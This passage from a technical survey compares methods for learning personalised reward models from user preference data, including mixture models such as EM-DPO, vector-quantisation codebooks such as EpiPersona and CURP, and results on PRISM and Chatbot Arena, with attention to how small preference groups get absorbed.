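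Chidambaram and colleagues base their general claim on a theorem that econometricians published in 2012. One choice from three or more responses by each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of preferences, without any identifiers, provided that:

- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between people;
- the features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero;
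- the responses a person sees don't depend on that person's tastes;
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, such as the mean and variance, to determine it.

Chatbot data often break the third condition. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their interests determined which responses they saw. However, they rated up to four answers to each opening prompt, so the dataset already contains choices among several responses. Splitting those ratings into anonymous pairs would discard the information that makes the groups identifiable. Keeping a participant identifier with each pair would preserve the record of which comparisons belong together.

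Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that many varied pairs determine a single person's weights, if the differences within the pairs cover every feature. But the proof requires the exact probability that the person makes each choice, which a single answer doesn't reveal. The number of different pairs needed also grows with the number of features, which is very large for realistic reward models. A mixture model needs much less data from each person, because the data only has to identify which group they belong to.

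### EM-DPO: one policy for each group

Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, applies the EM loop to policies instead of reward models. This works because the formula for the best policy under a reward can be inverted to recover the reward from the policy. The reward for a response depends on how much more likely the tuned policy is to write it than the starting model, up to a constant for each prompt. Each group therefore has its own copy of the language model, which supplies the probabilities for the membership step. The refitting step trains each copy with direct preference optimisation, weighting each user's pairs by the probability that the user belongs to that group. K-means clustering provides the first guess, since EM is sensitive to where it starts.

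The first test used opinion polls to simulate users, 15% of them from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions. A simulated Mexican, for example, had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, the same as the share of Mexicans who supported it in the poll. Each answer was paired with another option, chosen at random, as the rejected response.

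EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single policy trained on everyone. Training a separate policy on each country's labelled data achieved only 74.0%, so any method could gain little. EM-DPO raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%, but lowered it for Indonesia, the next smallest, from 73.2% to 71.5%.

EM-DPO looked better on reward margins, which measure how strongly a policy favours the chosen response. It beat even the policies trained with known countries. But a larger margin can just mean a more confident policy, and there was no similar gain in accuracy. The evaluation used whichever learned policy suited each country best, so it didn't count mistakes in assigning users to groups.

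The second test checked the theory about three-way comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected a single choice from each user.

| Accuracy | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
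| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

When trained on choices between two responses, EM-DPO was no more accurate overall than the single policy, as the theory predicts. Training on choices among three improved accuracy for both opposed groups but reduced it somewhat for the third. Part of this gain may come from having more data, because each choice among three responses gives two comparisons instead of one. Accuracy for the two opposed groups was also still about 18 points lower than was possible with known personalities, so the groups can be hard to find even when the data are enough to identify them in principle.

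Chidambaram and colleagues also combine the groups' policies into a single policy that limits the worst-off group's loss, for cases where the developer can't tell which group a user belongs to.

### What happens when there are too few groups

EM-DPO treats $K$ as a setting to tune. Choosing it too low has predictable consequences for the smallest groups.

Suppose 100 users each answer many questions about tone and about length. Seventy-five have the same preferences on both. Twenty disagree with them about tone only, and five disagree about length only. Everyone chooses their preferred response 90% of the time. If $K = 2$, the model has to combine two of these three groups. The extra loss below is summed over all 100 users, with each answering one question of each kind.

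| Groups the model combines | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| The 75 and the 5 | 7.8 |
| The 20 and the 5 | 12.4 |
| The 75 and the 20 | 24.4 |

The best fit gives the twenty users their own group and leaves the five with the majority. On length, the combined group's reward predicts the majority's choice with 85% probability, so it is right about the five only 10% of the time. More choices from the five don't help, because none of the groups matches their taste.

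A third group would fix this, but a developer might not notice the need for it, because it would raise overall accuracy by only two percentage points. That is well within the margin of error of a test as small as the one on Chatbot Arena. Even with a larger $K$, training may produce a different extra group, for example by splitting the majority into people with stronger and weaker preferences. Each extra group also adds work, since someone has to train and check a reward or policy for it.

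Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, give guarantees for a simpler method that assigns users to groups before fitting any rewards. For each user and item, it subtracts the number of times the user rejected the item from the number of times they chose it. With 50 items, this reduces each user's 1,225 possible comparisons to 50 much less noisy numbers. The method then clusters users with similar numbers and fits one Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. Placing a few users in the wrong cluster makes its estimated rewards only slightly less accurate.

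The guarantee covers almost all users and assumes that all groups are the same size. If there are about as many items as users, the number of comparisons required from each user grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Halving the group size doubles the number of groups, so each user must make about four times as many comparisons. Because the constants in the proof are large, with two groups, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, each user would have to compare about two thirds of all possible pairs. Proofs of this kind usually require far more data than a method needs in practice.

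The number of clusters is again fixed beforehand. The algorithm picks a random user as the centre of a cluster, adds everyone close enough, and repeats this with the remaining users until it has formed all the clusters. It then assigns anyone left over arbitrarily. A small group might get its own cluster if the algorithm picks one of its members as a centre, but otherwise its members can end up in a cluster that doesn't suit them. The method also needs different users to compare the same items, which rarely happens when people write their own prompts.

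### Choosing a group from context

A user's group may matter less than what they want at the moment. *MiCRo* (2025) first uses ordinary preference pairs to train a mixture of reward heads, which are small output layers that each give their own score. It then trains a router that weights each head according to the context. Training the router takes only 50 labelled examples for each attribute, such as a criterion for a good answer.

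Without a router, the heads have fixed weights, so all users get the same combined score for a response. With a router, the weights can shift towards a rare preference as soon as the context indicates it, even for a new user with no past choices. But the dataset used for the router states the criterion behind each choice, so the test doesn't show whether the method can recognise a hidden group from behaviour. The router has little information about a user who never says what they want. Changing the weights also can't capture a preference that none of the heads learned.

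*MiCRo* also tried setting the weights from a few of a user's labelled choices instead. This worked better with *MiCRo*'s heads than with the heads from the method that introduced the technique, which suggests that the mixture training produces useful heads. *MiCRo* still presents the router as more practical for new users.

### Varying the strength of preferences

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, avoid choosing a number of groups by letting preferences vary in strength. Their training loss is

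$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\,\sigma(s\,\Delta)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead in reward and $s$ is a positive number for how strongly a preference affects a choice. Training learns the distribution $p(s)$ together with the policy. With one kind of distribution it estimates the inner average from 16 random draws, and with another it uses an exact formula.

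Because $s$ is always positive, every value of it favours the same response. In the 80/20 population, the model still predicts A for everyone and can only treat the minority's choices as weak preferences or careless choices, which reduces their influence. Suppose $s$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, and a user picks a response that the model ranks 5 points lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap then has size 0.15, compared with 0.99 if $s$ were always 1.

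Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO raised the overall performance of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, by 11.2 points. On PRISM, it also raised the average margin across demographic subgroups, with each subgroup counted equally. This is useful evidence about groups defined by age, gender or education, but it doesn't show that the method serves people with rare preferences. The margins measure confidence as well as correctness, and the model draws $s$ separately for each comparison, so it stores nothing about any particular user.

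### Matching the votes

A set of reward models can represent disagreement without assigning anyone to a group. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and training adjusts the models until each response's share of the votes matches the share of people who chose it. If 20% of people prefer verse, one model in five should score it higher.

If all models in the set have equal votes, the number of models limits how small a minority the set can represent. With ten models, support for a response can be 0% or 10% but not 2%, which would take 50 models. Unequal votes remove that limit, though a model with 2% of the vote still has little effect on how well the set fits the data.

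Matching the vote shares also doesn't show which preferences belong to the same people. Suppose 20% of people prefer verse and 20% prefer short answers. The shares would be the same whether one model represented both preferences or two models represented one each. Matching the shares can't distinguish an undecided population from a divided one either. If everyone picks between two responses at random, two opposed models match the 50% share perfectly, even though no opposed groups exist.

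### Learning from anonymised crowds

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, seem to get around the limits on anonymous data. They work with simulated driving and robot tasks instead of text, and their method, P3L, uses weighted directions instead of groups. It has four steps:

1. An encoder turns each recorded behaviour into an embedding, without using any preferences.
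2. For each pair, the method subtracts the rejected behaviour's embedding from the chosen one's.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives a small set of directions. The method keeps each one along with its opposite.
4. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well.

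Including the opposites lets the mixture represent a user who wants the reverse of what everyone else wants, even though the weights are positive and sum to one.

| Task | One reward for everyone | P3L without identities | P3L with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Robot arm, four targets | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
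| Kitchen robot, two tasks | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Kitchen robot, four tasks | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

These accuracies on unseen comparisons are consistent with the identifiability results, because P3L hardly uses the crowd's choices when the data doesn't include user identities. Swapping the chosen and rejected behaviours reverses the sign of their difference but doesn't change its length along any direction. The choices affect PCA only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts first. The directions PCA finds therefore mostly describe how behaviours differ, and the new user's preferences come from their own answers.

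P3L could suit minorities well because it can find a direction that has few supporters, and the weights in the last step don't depend on how common a preference is. When Kalra and colleagues left some types of user out of training and then tested on them with 30 answers each, accuracy was 78.0% for driving and 94.3% for the robot arm, almost the same as when those types were included. VPL, the latent-code method from the previous section, scored about 42% on both. But the number of directions is fixed in advance, so P3L can miss a preference about something that varies little between behaviours, even if many users share it.

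Predicting choices was also much easier than acting on them. The anonymous version and the version with identities differed by six percentage points in prediction accuracy. But in the kitchen with four tasks, robots trained on the anonymous version's rewards completed the user's preferred task only 5% of the time, compared with 66% for those trained on the other version's.

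## Discrete codebooks of preferences

A mixture model puts each user in one of a finite number of groups. A discrete codebook also has a finite list of patterns, but it can represent a user by several entries, one for each piece of the user's history. Someone who likes numbered lists and distrusts medical advice from chatbots could share one entry with other people who like lists and another with other sceptics, so the model wouldn't need a separate group for people with both traits.

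A codebook's entries are vectors called codewords, and vector quantisation means replacing a vector with the nearest codeword. Engineers have used it to compress data since the early 1980s. With 256 codewords, the number of the nearest one fits in a single byte, whereas the original vector might take up thousands. This compression loses some accuracy, because vectors replaced by the same codeword can no longer be told apart.

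### Training a network that contains a lookup

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put vector quantisation inside a neural network and trained it on images and speech. Each training step has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the input into a vector $w$.
2. A lookup finds the nearest codeword, $m^* = \arg\min_m \lVert w - c_m \rVert$, and passes $c_{m^*}$ to the rest of the network in place of $w$.
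3. The training algorithm computes the loss and passes its gradient back to the encoder as if the lookup had not happened.
4. Each codeword moves towards the vectors that the lookup assigned to it.

The third part is necessary because a tiny change in $w$ almost never changes which codeword is nearest, so the true gradient through the lookup is zero almost everywhere and the encoder would learn nothing from it. Copying the gradient across the lookup gives the encoder a usable direction for its updates. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the copied gradient as biased but effective.

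For example, suppose $w$ is the single number 0.6, the nearest codeword is 1, and the loss is $(q-2)^2$, where $q$ is the value that reaches the rest of the network. The encoder receives the slope of the loss at 1, which is −2. Without the lookup, it would have received the slope at 0.6, which is −2.8. The error of 0.8 is the curvature of the loss, 2, times the distance to the codeword, 0.4. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, use the same product as a general upper bound on the error. A user whose vectors lie far from every codeword may therefore also provide a less reliable training signal.

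The fourth part can use a running average. For each codeword, the algorithm keeps a count $N_m$ and a sum $E_m$, and updates them after every batch:

$$N_m \leftarrow \rho N_m + (1-\rho)\, n_m, \qquad E_m \leftarrow \rho E_m + (1-\rho) \sum_{w \to m} w, \qquad c_m = \frac{E_m}{N_m}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of vectors in the batch that the lookup assigned to codeword $m$, the sum runs over those vectors, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the influence of old batches decays. Suppose a codeword is at 1.0 with a count of 10, and the lookup assigns it 20 vectors from the next batch, with an average of 1.3. With $\rho = 0.9$, the count becomes 11, the sum becomes 11.6, and the codeword moves to 1.05. If the lookup assigns it no vectors, the count and the sum shrink by the same factor, so the codeword stays where it is.

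The encoder's outputs could still drift faster than the codewords can follow. A commitment loss discourages this by penalising the squared distance between each output and its codeword, with the codeword held fixed. Van den Oord and colleagues found that results hardly changed when they varied the weight on this loss from 0.1 to 2.

They also report that quantisation avoids posterior collapse, in which the model ignores the code. In the latent-code models described earlier, the encoder could reduce its penalty by giving every user the same Gaussian distribution. Here the encoder always picks exactly one of $K$ codewords, and the penalty against a uniform choice is $\ln K$ whichever it picks, so giving every user the same codeword doesn't reduce it. This removes one cause of collapse, but Kim and Kim's experiments suggested that the penalty wasn't the only cause, and codebooks also have their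 own failure mode.

### Codebook collapse

In codebook collapse, only a few codewords are in use. The lookup assigns the encoder's outputs to codewords that happen to start near them, and only those codewords move. As the outputs change during training, they get further from the unused codewords. Fang and colleagues illustrated this with encoder outputs scattered over one disc and codewords scattered over another. Only 2% of the codewords were used when the discs were far apart, compared with all of them when the discs coincided.

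The utilisation rate is the share of codewords that receive at least one vector. It can be high even when use is very uneven, so Fang and colleagues also measure perplexity, $\exp(-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m)$, where $p_m$ is codeword $m$'s share of the vectors. If four codewords receive 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the vectors, the utilisation rate is 100%, but the perplexity is only about 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a single codeword.

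A larger codebook doesn't necessarily help. The percentages below come from networks that Fang and colleagues trained on photographs of faces.

| Codewords available | In use, original method | In use, running averages |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.8% (about 620) | 14.0% (about 2,300) |
| 50,000 | 1.2% (about 600) | 10.3% (about 5,150) |
| 100,000 | 0.6% (about 600) | 2.7% (about 2,700) |

The original method used about 600 codewords regardless of codebook size. Fang and colleagues raised codeword use to 100% in all three cases by adding a loss that matches the codewords' mean and covariance to those of the encoder's outputs. However, these codebooks are far larger than the ones for users' preferences, and results for photographs may not apply to people's choices.

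### EpiPersona: from choices to codewords

Zhang and colleagues designed EpiPersona to separate a person's lasting traits from what they wanted in one conversation. Someone who chooses a short answer about train times may like short answers in general, or may just be late for a train. The method turns past choices into codewords, then combines the codewords with the current conversation:

1. A language model reads a past preference pair, including which response the user chose, with an instruction to infer the lasting trait behind the choice. It outputs a vector instead of writing its answer in words.
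2. A further network projects the encoded history into a space with fewer dimensions, producing one vector for each window, a stretch of history whose size developers can adjust.
3. The lookup replaces each window's vector with the nearest codeword, from a codebook of 256 for PRISM or 64 for Chatbot Arena. The resulting sequence of codewords represents the user.
4. Another model takes the codewords and the current conversation, and predicts what the user wants.

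The last step has two versions. EpiPersona-B is a personalised reward model trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. EpiPersona-A generates a description of the user's likely values, style and purpose, and a separate language model uses it to predict the user's choice. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, generated example descriptions for training from users' actual choices.

A new user's history goes through the same steps with the codebook fixed, so adding a user requires no extra training. A small codebook is also more flexible than a small set of groups, because it represents each user with a sequence of codewords. With ten windows and 32 codewords, there are $32^{10}$ possible sequences, about a million billion. But the codewords still limit which traits the sequence can record.

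The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{commit}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The task loss rewards accurate predictions or descriptions, and the commitment loss works as described above. The diversity loss is there to prevent codebook collapse. It first calculates how similar each window's vector $w$ is to each codeword, using soft shares that add up to one:

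$$a_m(w) = \frac{e^{\cos(w,\,c_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(w,\,c_j)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

It then averages these shares over the windows to get $\bar p_m$ for each codeword, and sums $\bar p_m \ln \bar p_m$ over the codewords. The sum is the negative of the entropy, so it is lowest when all codewords have equal average shares. With four codewords, it ranges from −1.39 when the shares are equal to 0 when one codeword has the whole share. This loss affects only the encoder, pushing it to spread out its outputs.

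The diversity loss has only a weak effect. If every window points exactly along the same one of 256 codewords, at right angles to the rest, that codeword's soft share is still only 2.8%, and the weighted loss is 0.003 above its minimum. The published formula also averages over the windows of a single user, so as written it favours spreading each person's history over many codewords, even when all their choices reflect the same taste.

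### Resetting rarely used codewords

To further guard against collapse, EpiPersona sets the starting codewords with K-means clustering, so they begin close to real data. It also resets a codeword when its running count $N_m$ falls below 1.

The reset rule could repeatedly reset codewords that represent small groups' preferences. A codeword's count settles near the average number of vectors it receives per batch. Zhang and colleagues used batches of eight examples. Suppose each example includes a history with ten windows, and 1% of users have a rare taste with its own codeword. Even if all their windows use that codeword, its average count is $8 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 0.8$, so the rule would keep resetting it. For a group of 5%, the average count would be 4, which is high enough to avoid this. These figures are calculated from the rule, and the experiments did not test them. If each batch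 contained more windows, the rule would affect only smaller groups.

The same rule limits how many codewords can remain in steady use. The counts add up to the number of windows in a batch, which is 80 in this example, so at most 80 codewords can have a count of 1 or more at once.

### What the EpiPersona ablations found

When an ablation removed the diversity loss, the share of codewords in use often fell below 25% with a codebook of 128 and below 10% with a codebook of 256. With the loss, the share stayed above 50% for the smaller codebook and 30% for the larger one. It also fluctuated by less than 10%, compared with up to 30% for the smaller codebook and about 20% for the larger one without the loss.

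Codebooks of 32 and 64 codewords were almost fully in use, while the codebook of 128 had 50% in use, or 64 codewords, and the codebook of 256 had 30%, or about 77. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of codewords needed depends on how diverse the preferences in the dataset are. That is plausible, but the reset rule could also explain the result, because the number of windows in each batch limits how many codewords can stay in use. Varying the batch size would help to separate the two explanations.

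Using more of a codebook doesn't necessarily improve predictions. The diversity-loss comparison measured codebook use and stability, but not accuracy. In a separate test on PRISM, accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across codebook sizes of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. A large codebook that has partly collapsed might therefore predict about as well, on average, as one that hasn't collapsed.

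As with an extra group in a mixture model, though, an extra codeword could help a small group considerably while barely changing the average.

Zhang and colleagues also removed quantisation and, separately, the component that infers a trait from each choice. The table gives accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of EpiPersona-A | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.38 ± 1.25% | 66.07 ± 3.98% |
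| Without quantisation | 57.56 ± 1.13% | 62.66 ± 4.01% |
| Without inferring traits | 57.99 ± 1.13% | 64.36 ± 4.01% |

On PRISM, quantisation appears to add 1.8 points. The intervals overlap slightly, at 58.1% to 60.6% with quantisation and 56.4% to 58.7% without it, and they may be too narrow. The usual formula gives a margin of about 1.75 points for 3,033 independent pairs, but the published margins are roughly what it would give if every pair were counted twice. However, both versions predicted the same pairs, which usually makes a difference between them more reliable than it looks from separate intervals. A real gain seems likely on PRISM, but it could be very small. On Arena, the margins are too wide to tell whether there is a gain.

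All these results are for EpiPersona-A, which writes descriptions for another model to read. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same ablation on the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether quantisation makes a personalised reward model more accurate.

### CURP: codewords for parts of an embedding

*CURP* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook to help a language model write and classify text as a particular person would. It has no reward model, and it uses people's past tweets, reviews, headlines and similar records instead of preference pairs. It is still a useful comparison because it handles the codebook differently.

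CURP uses product quantisation, which splits each vector into parts and looks up each part in its own codebook. A frozen encoder turns one item from a user's history into an embedding of 768 numbers. CURP divides this embedding into four parts of 192 numbers, and the codebook for each part has 1,000 entries. The four codebooks contain 4,000 vectors in total but can represent a trillion combinations.

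Wang and colleagues set the starting codewords with balanced k-means, a version of k-means that requires all clusters to be almost the same size. They took 100,000 items from users' histories and sorted each part of the embeddings into 1,000 clusters of 100 members. The algorithm alternates between moving each cluster's centre to the average of its members and exchanging members between clusters when this brings items closer to their centres and keeps the cluster sizes balanced.

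The codewords then continue to train on a weighted sum of three losses:

- The reconstruction loss, with weight 1, is the squared distance between each embedding and its quantised version.
- The diversity loss, with weight 0.1, pushes apart the two closest codewords, up to a limit.
- The usage loss, with weight 0.3, adds up the variance in how often codewords are used, the share of codewords not in use, and the shortfall in entropy from perfectly even use.

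The usage loss as printed depends only on counts, which change in jumps, so it provides no gradient unless training replaces the counts with something smoother. The balanced start may therefore explain much of the even use of codewords. When Wang and colleagues started from random codewords instead, very few were used, and the codebook could collapse.

In a second stage of training, CURP learns to use the codewords. One component selects those relevant to the current request, and another summarises the whole history in four vectors. Both go into the input of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model whose parameters stay fixed.

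CURP did best on most measures across six tasks. In one task, choosing the tag that a particular user would give a film, its accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 58.7% for the closest competitor and 34.5% without personalisation. CURP did much worse at choosing which of two references an author would cite. Its accuracy there was 51.8%, barely better than guessing, while a simple search for similar papers in the author's history led to 57.9%.

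Quantisation doesn't explain CURP's success. Without it, accuracy on film tags rose slightly to 63.4%. Six of the eight scores in the ablation improved, one stayed the same and one got worse, though most of the differences were tiny. Wang and colleagues keep quantisation because they think it makes the system less sensitive to wording. When they had a language model rephrase the histories of 100 users, CURP's outputs changed less than those of the other methods.

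Ignoring differences in wording is useful, but a code can ignore too much. Wang and colleagues show four cases in which two users gave the same film different tags, such as "dystopia" and "thought-provoking". In each case, both entries received identical codewords because the codes reflected the film's description and not the tag. Wang and colleagues treat this as a strength, since the codes capture content instead of "user-specific label noise". For preference data it would be a serious fault, because two users who made opposite choices between the same responses would receive identical codes. EpiPersona's encoder avoids this problem because its input includes which response the user chose.

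### How a codebook can absorb a small group

A small group can also disappear when its members' vectors are distinct. The examples in this part come from reasoning about how quantisation works, not from experiments.

Suppose the encoder represents each user by one number. Fifty users are at 0, 45 are at 1 and five are at 1.6, and the codebook has two codewords. One way to divide them is to give the fifty their own codeword and store the other two groups together, at their average:

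$$\frac{45 \times 1 + 5 \times 1.6}{50} = 1.06$$

The total squared error is then $45 \times 0.06^2 + 5 \times 0.54^2 = 1.62$. Giving the five their own codeword would mean combining the 50 and the 45, which would raise the total to 23.7. The error is therefore lowest when the five are stored at 1.06. Each of them is 0.54 from that codeword, nine times as far as each of the 45.

That distance may be enough to reverse the predicted preference. Suppose the reward model has learned a gap of $4(1.3 - c)$ in favour of response A for a user stored at $c$. With the users' exact positions, it would predict that the 45 each choose A 77% of the time and the five each choose it 23% of the time. With all 50 stored at 1.06, it predicts 72% for everyone. This changes the prediction for the 45 only slightly, but it wrongly predicts that the five prefer A.

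In general, storing groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ users together adds an error of

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, d^2$$

where $d$ is the distance between the groups. When one group is much smaller, this is roughly its size times $d^2$. To get their own codeword, the five would have to be about 2.3 away from the 45, more than twice the distance between the 45 and the fifty.

A third codeword would solve the problem here, but only because everyone in each group is at exactly the same point. If the fifty were instead spread around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, splitting them between two codewords would reduce the error by about 2.0, while separating the five would reduce it by 1.62. The extra codeword would therefore go to the largest group, even if the differences among its members hardly affect their choices.

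The encoder can counteract this because its outputs change during training. If the five users keep choosing B, the task loss pushes their vectors away from those of the 45, which makes a separate codeword more useful. But the commitment loss pulls the same vectors back towards 1.06, and the five users provide only a small share of the data that could train the encoder to distinguish them. CURP's encoder is frozen, so it can't make this correction.

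Another option is residual quantisation, which adds further layers of codewords, each storing the error left by the layers before it. *Discrete Preference Learning for Personalized Multimodal Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses four layers of 96 codewords each to turn people's tastes in films and advertisements into discrete tokens that guide image and text generators. In the example, the errors left by the first layer are 0 for the fifty, −0.06 for the 45 and 0.54 for the five. A second layer with codewords at −0.03 and 0.54 would return the five to 1.6.

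When clusters must be equal in size, a small group can be merged with other users however distinctive it is. If an algorithm sorts 1,000 users into 20 equal clusters, each cluster has 50 members, so a group of ten must share with at least 40 other people. If the ten are at 5 on some scale and the other 40 are at 0, the cluster's centre is at 1, much closer to the 40 than to the ten. Ordinary k-means could give the ten their own cluster, and the further they were from everyone else, the more this would reduce the clustering error.

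CURP's balanced clusters contain items from users' histories, not users. With 100 items per cluster, a kind of behaviour that appears only 20 times in the sample has to share a cluster with 80 other items. This is strictly true only at the start, because the codewords can move afterwards, although the usage loss still favours using them equally. Splitting embeddings into four parts may also help keep rare behaviour distinct, because items that share a codeword in one part can differ in another.

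Neither paper shows how often real users with rare preferences are absorbed in this way. Zhang and colleagues give the needs of minority groups as a reason for their work, but they don't report accuracy separately for minority users. They report average accuracy, and break down the results by the number of past choices and by how closely the current conversation resembles earlier ones. Wang and colleagues divide users only by length of history. A developer could start by measuring how far each user's vectors are from their codewords, then checking whether accuracy is lower for the users who are furthest away. This would find users like the five at 1.6, but not those whom the encoder had already placed among the majority.

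## How well these models predict the choices of new users

The accuracies in the last four sections come from different datasets, filters and base models, so they don't give a fair ranking of the representations. PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, allows a fairer ranking. Every method gets the same new users and the same short history for each user, then predicts what that user chose in other conversations.

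### Seven reward models on the same choices

Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to compare EpiPersona, their codebook method, with five other reward models. The table also includes PAL, which Ryan and colleagues had tested on the same users. The 3B and 8B columns are for Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward model | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B |
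|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 56.6 ± 1.5% | 57.1 ± 1.6% | 51.9 ± 5.3% | 54.1 ± 5.4% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 55.3 ± 1.3% | 56.5 ± 1.2% | 53.9 ± 4.1% | 56.7 ± 4.1% |
| VPL (latent code) | 58.3 ± 1.8% | 58.2 ± 1.8% | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.9 ± 5.7% |
| PAL (prototypes) | 56.8 ± 1.8% | 54.2 ± 1.7% | 60.6 ± 5.6% | 56.7 ± 5.8% |
| LoRe (blended rewards) | 53.6 ± 1.8% | 51.7 ± 1.8% | 53.2 ± 6.0% | 52.5 ± 5.6% |
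| Meta Reward Modeling | 55.7 ± 1.8% | 57.1 ± 1.7% | 56.8 ± 5.6% | 56.7 ± 5.6% |
| EpiPersona (codebook) | 60.2 ± 1.8% | 58.5 ± 1.8% | 59.6 ± 5.7% | 57.5 ± 5.1% |

With the 8B model on PRISM, EpiPersona is 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the pooled reward. Its interval runs from 56.8% to 60.3% and the pooled reward's from 55.6% to 58.7%, so there may be no real difference. If the two models were tested on separate sets of pairs, each set would need about 9,000 pairs to distinguish a gap this small from chance, and PRISM has 3,033. The intervals do support the conclusions that LoRe is worse than every model except PAL, and that PAL is worse than VPL and EpiPersona. LoRe may be no better than guessing.

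The 3B results are better evidence for personalisation. EpiPersona leads the pooled reward by 3.7 points, and the intervals don't overlap. It also clearly beats Group Preference Optimization, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling, but it does not clearly beat VPL or PAL. Oddly, EpiPersona is less accurate with the larger model and loses most of its lead.

On Arena, all the intervals overlap, so even EpiPersona's 7.7-point lead over the pooled reward with the 3B model could be due to chance. PAL scored higher than EpiPersona in that comparison.

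The comparison is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. The figures for Group Preference Optimization and VPL match Ryan and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining those models. The PRISM margins are also calculated as if every choice were independent, although each of the 378 test users made about eight choices, and one person's choices tend to be similar.

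### A description of the user in words

Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, represents a user by a piece of text. It builds the text in four steps:

1. A language model looks at each of the user's past pairs without seeing the choice, guesses which response the user picked, and explains its guess. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations behind wrong guesses.
2. It tries ten random selections of past pairs and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict other past choices, which it has set aside for this purpose.
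3. The language model turns those explanations into a persona, a short description of what the user likes.
4. With the persona in the prompt, another ten trials pick out the past choices that work best as examples.

A language model then reads the persona and the examples and predicts which of two new responses the user will choose. Ryan and colleagues also tested the two parts separately.

| What the judge knows about the user | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B |
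|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 53.7% |
| Selected past choices | 54.9% | 57.8% | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| Both | 53.3% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 62.0% |

For the 70B model, the whole gain came from the past choices. It did slightly worse with the persona alone than with no information, and adding the persona to the past choices didn't help. The 8B model may have benefited from personas on Arena, but the margin is about four points. It did better with persona-writing instructions that Ryan and colleagues had refined using the 70B model, reaching 61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM.

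Past choices were also more useful to the large model than demographic details. With demographics, its accuracy on PRISM was 53.9%. The order reversed for a 3B judge, which reached 55.0% with demographics and 52.2% with the best version of SynthesizeMe. Small models may be better at applying stereotypes than at inferring a user's preferences from examples.

### More data from everyone

A pooled reward model trained on more data achieved the best results on the benchmark. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered versions of PRISM and Arena, and the 8B model reached 64.3% on PRISM and 68.3% on Arena. The best personalised reward model in the table above reached 60.2% on PRISM.

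The unfiltered PRISM training data have 43,532 entries, while the benchmark's training portion has 6,369 pairs. The pooled reward in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which presumably used the smaller set, scored 57.1%. Training on more choices from other people therefore seems to have added about seven points, compared with 1.4 points for EpiPersona's codebook. The comparison is imperfect because the larger set also included the test users' own histories, though these were not labeled by user.

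Ryan and colleagues then also gave this reward model the personas and examples. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% on PRISM and rose to 69.7% on Arena, but both changes are within the margin of error. Much of what the smaller models miss is therefore taste that users share, even on the benchmark's deliberately contentious comparisons.

### Responses of similar quality

If shared judgements of quality predict choices so well, a test of personalisation should use pairs in which both responses are good. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PersonalRewardBench, is such a test. It has 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covers the points and another that avoids them.

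People rated both responses from 1 to 5. For meeting the person's wishes, the preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the others about 1.5. The preferred responses also scored higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the gap was much smaller, with scores of at least 4.9 against 4.3 to 4.7 for the others.

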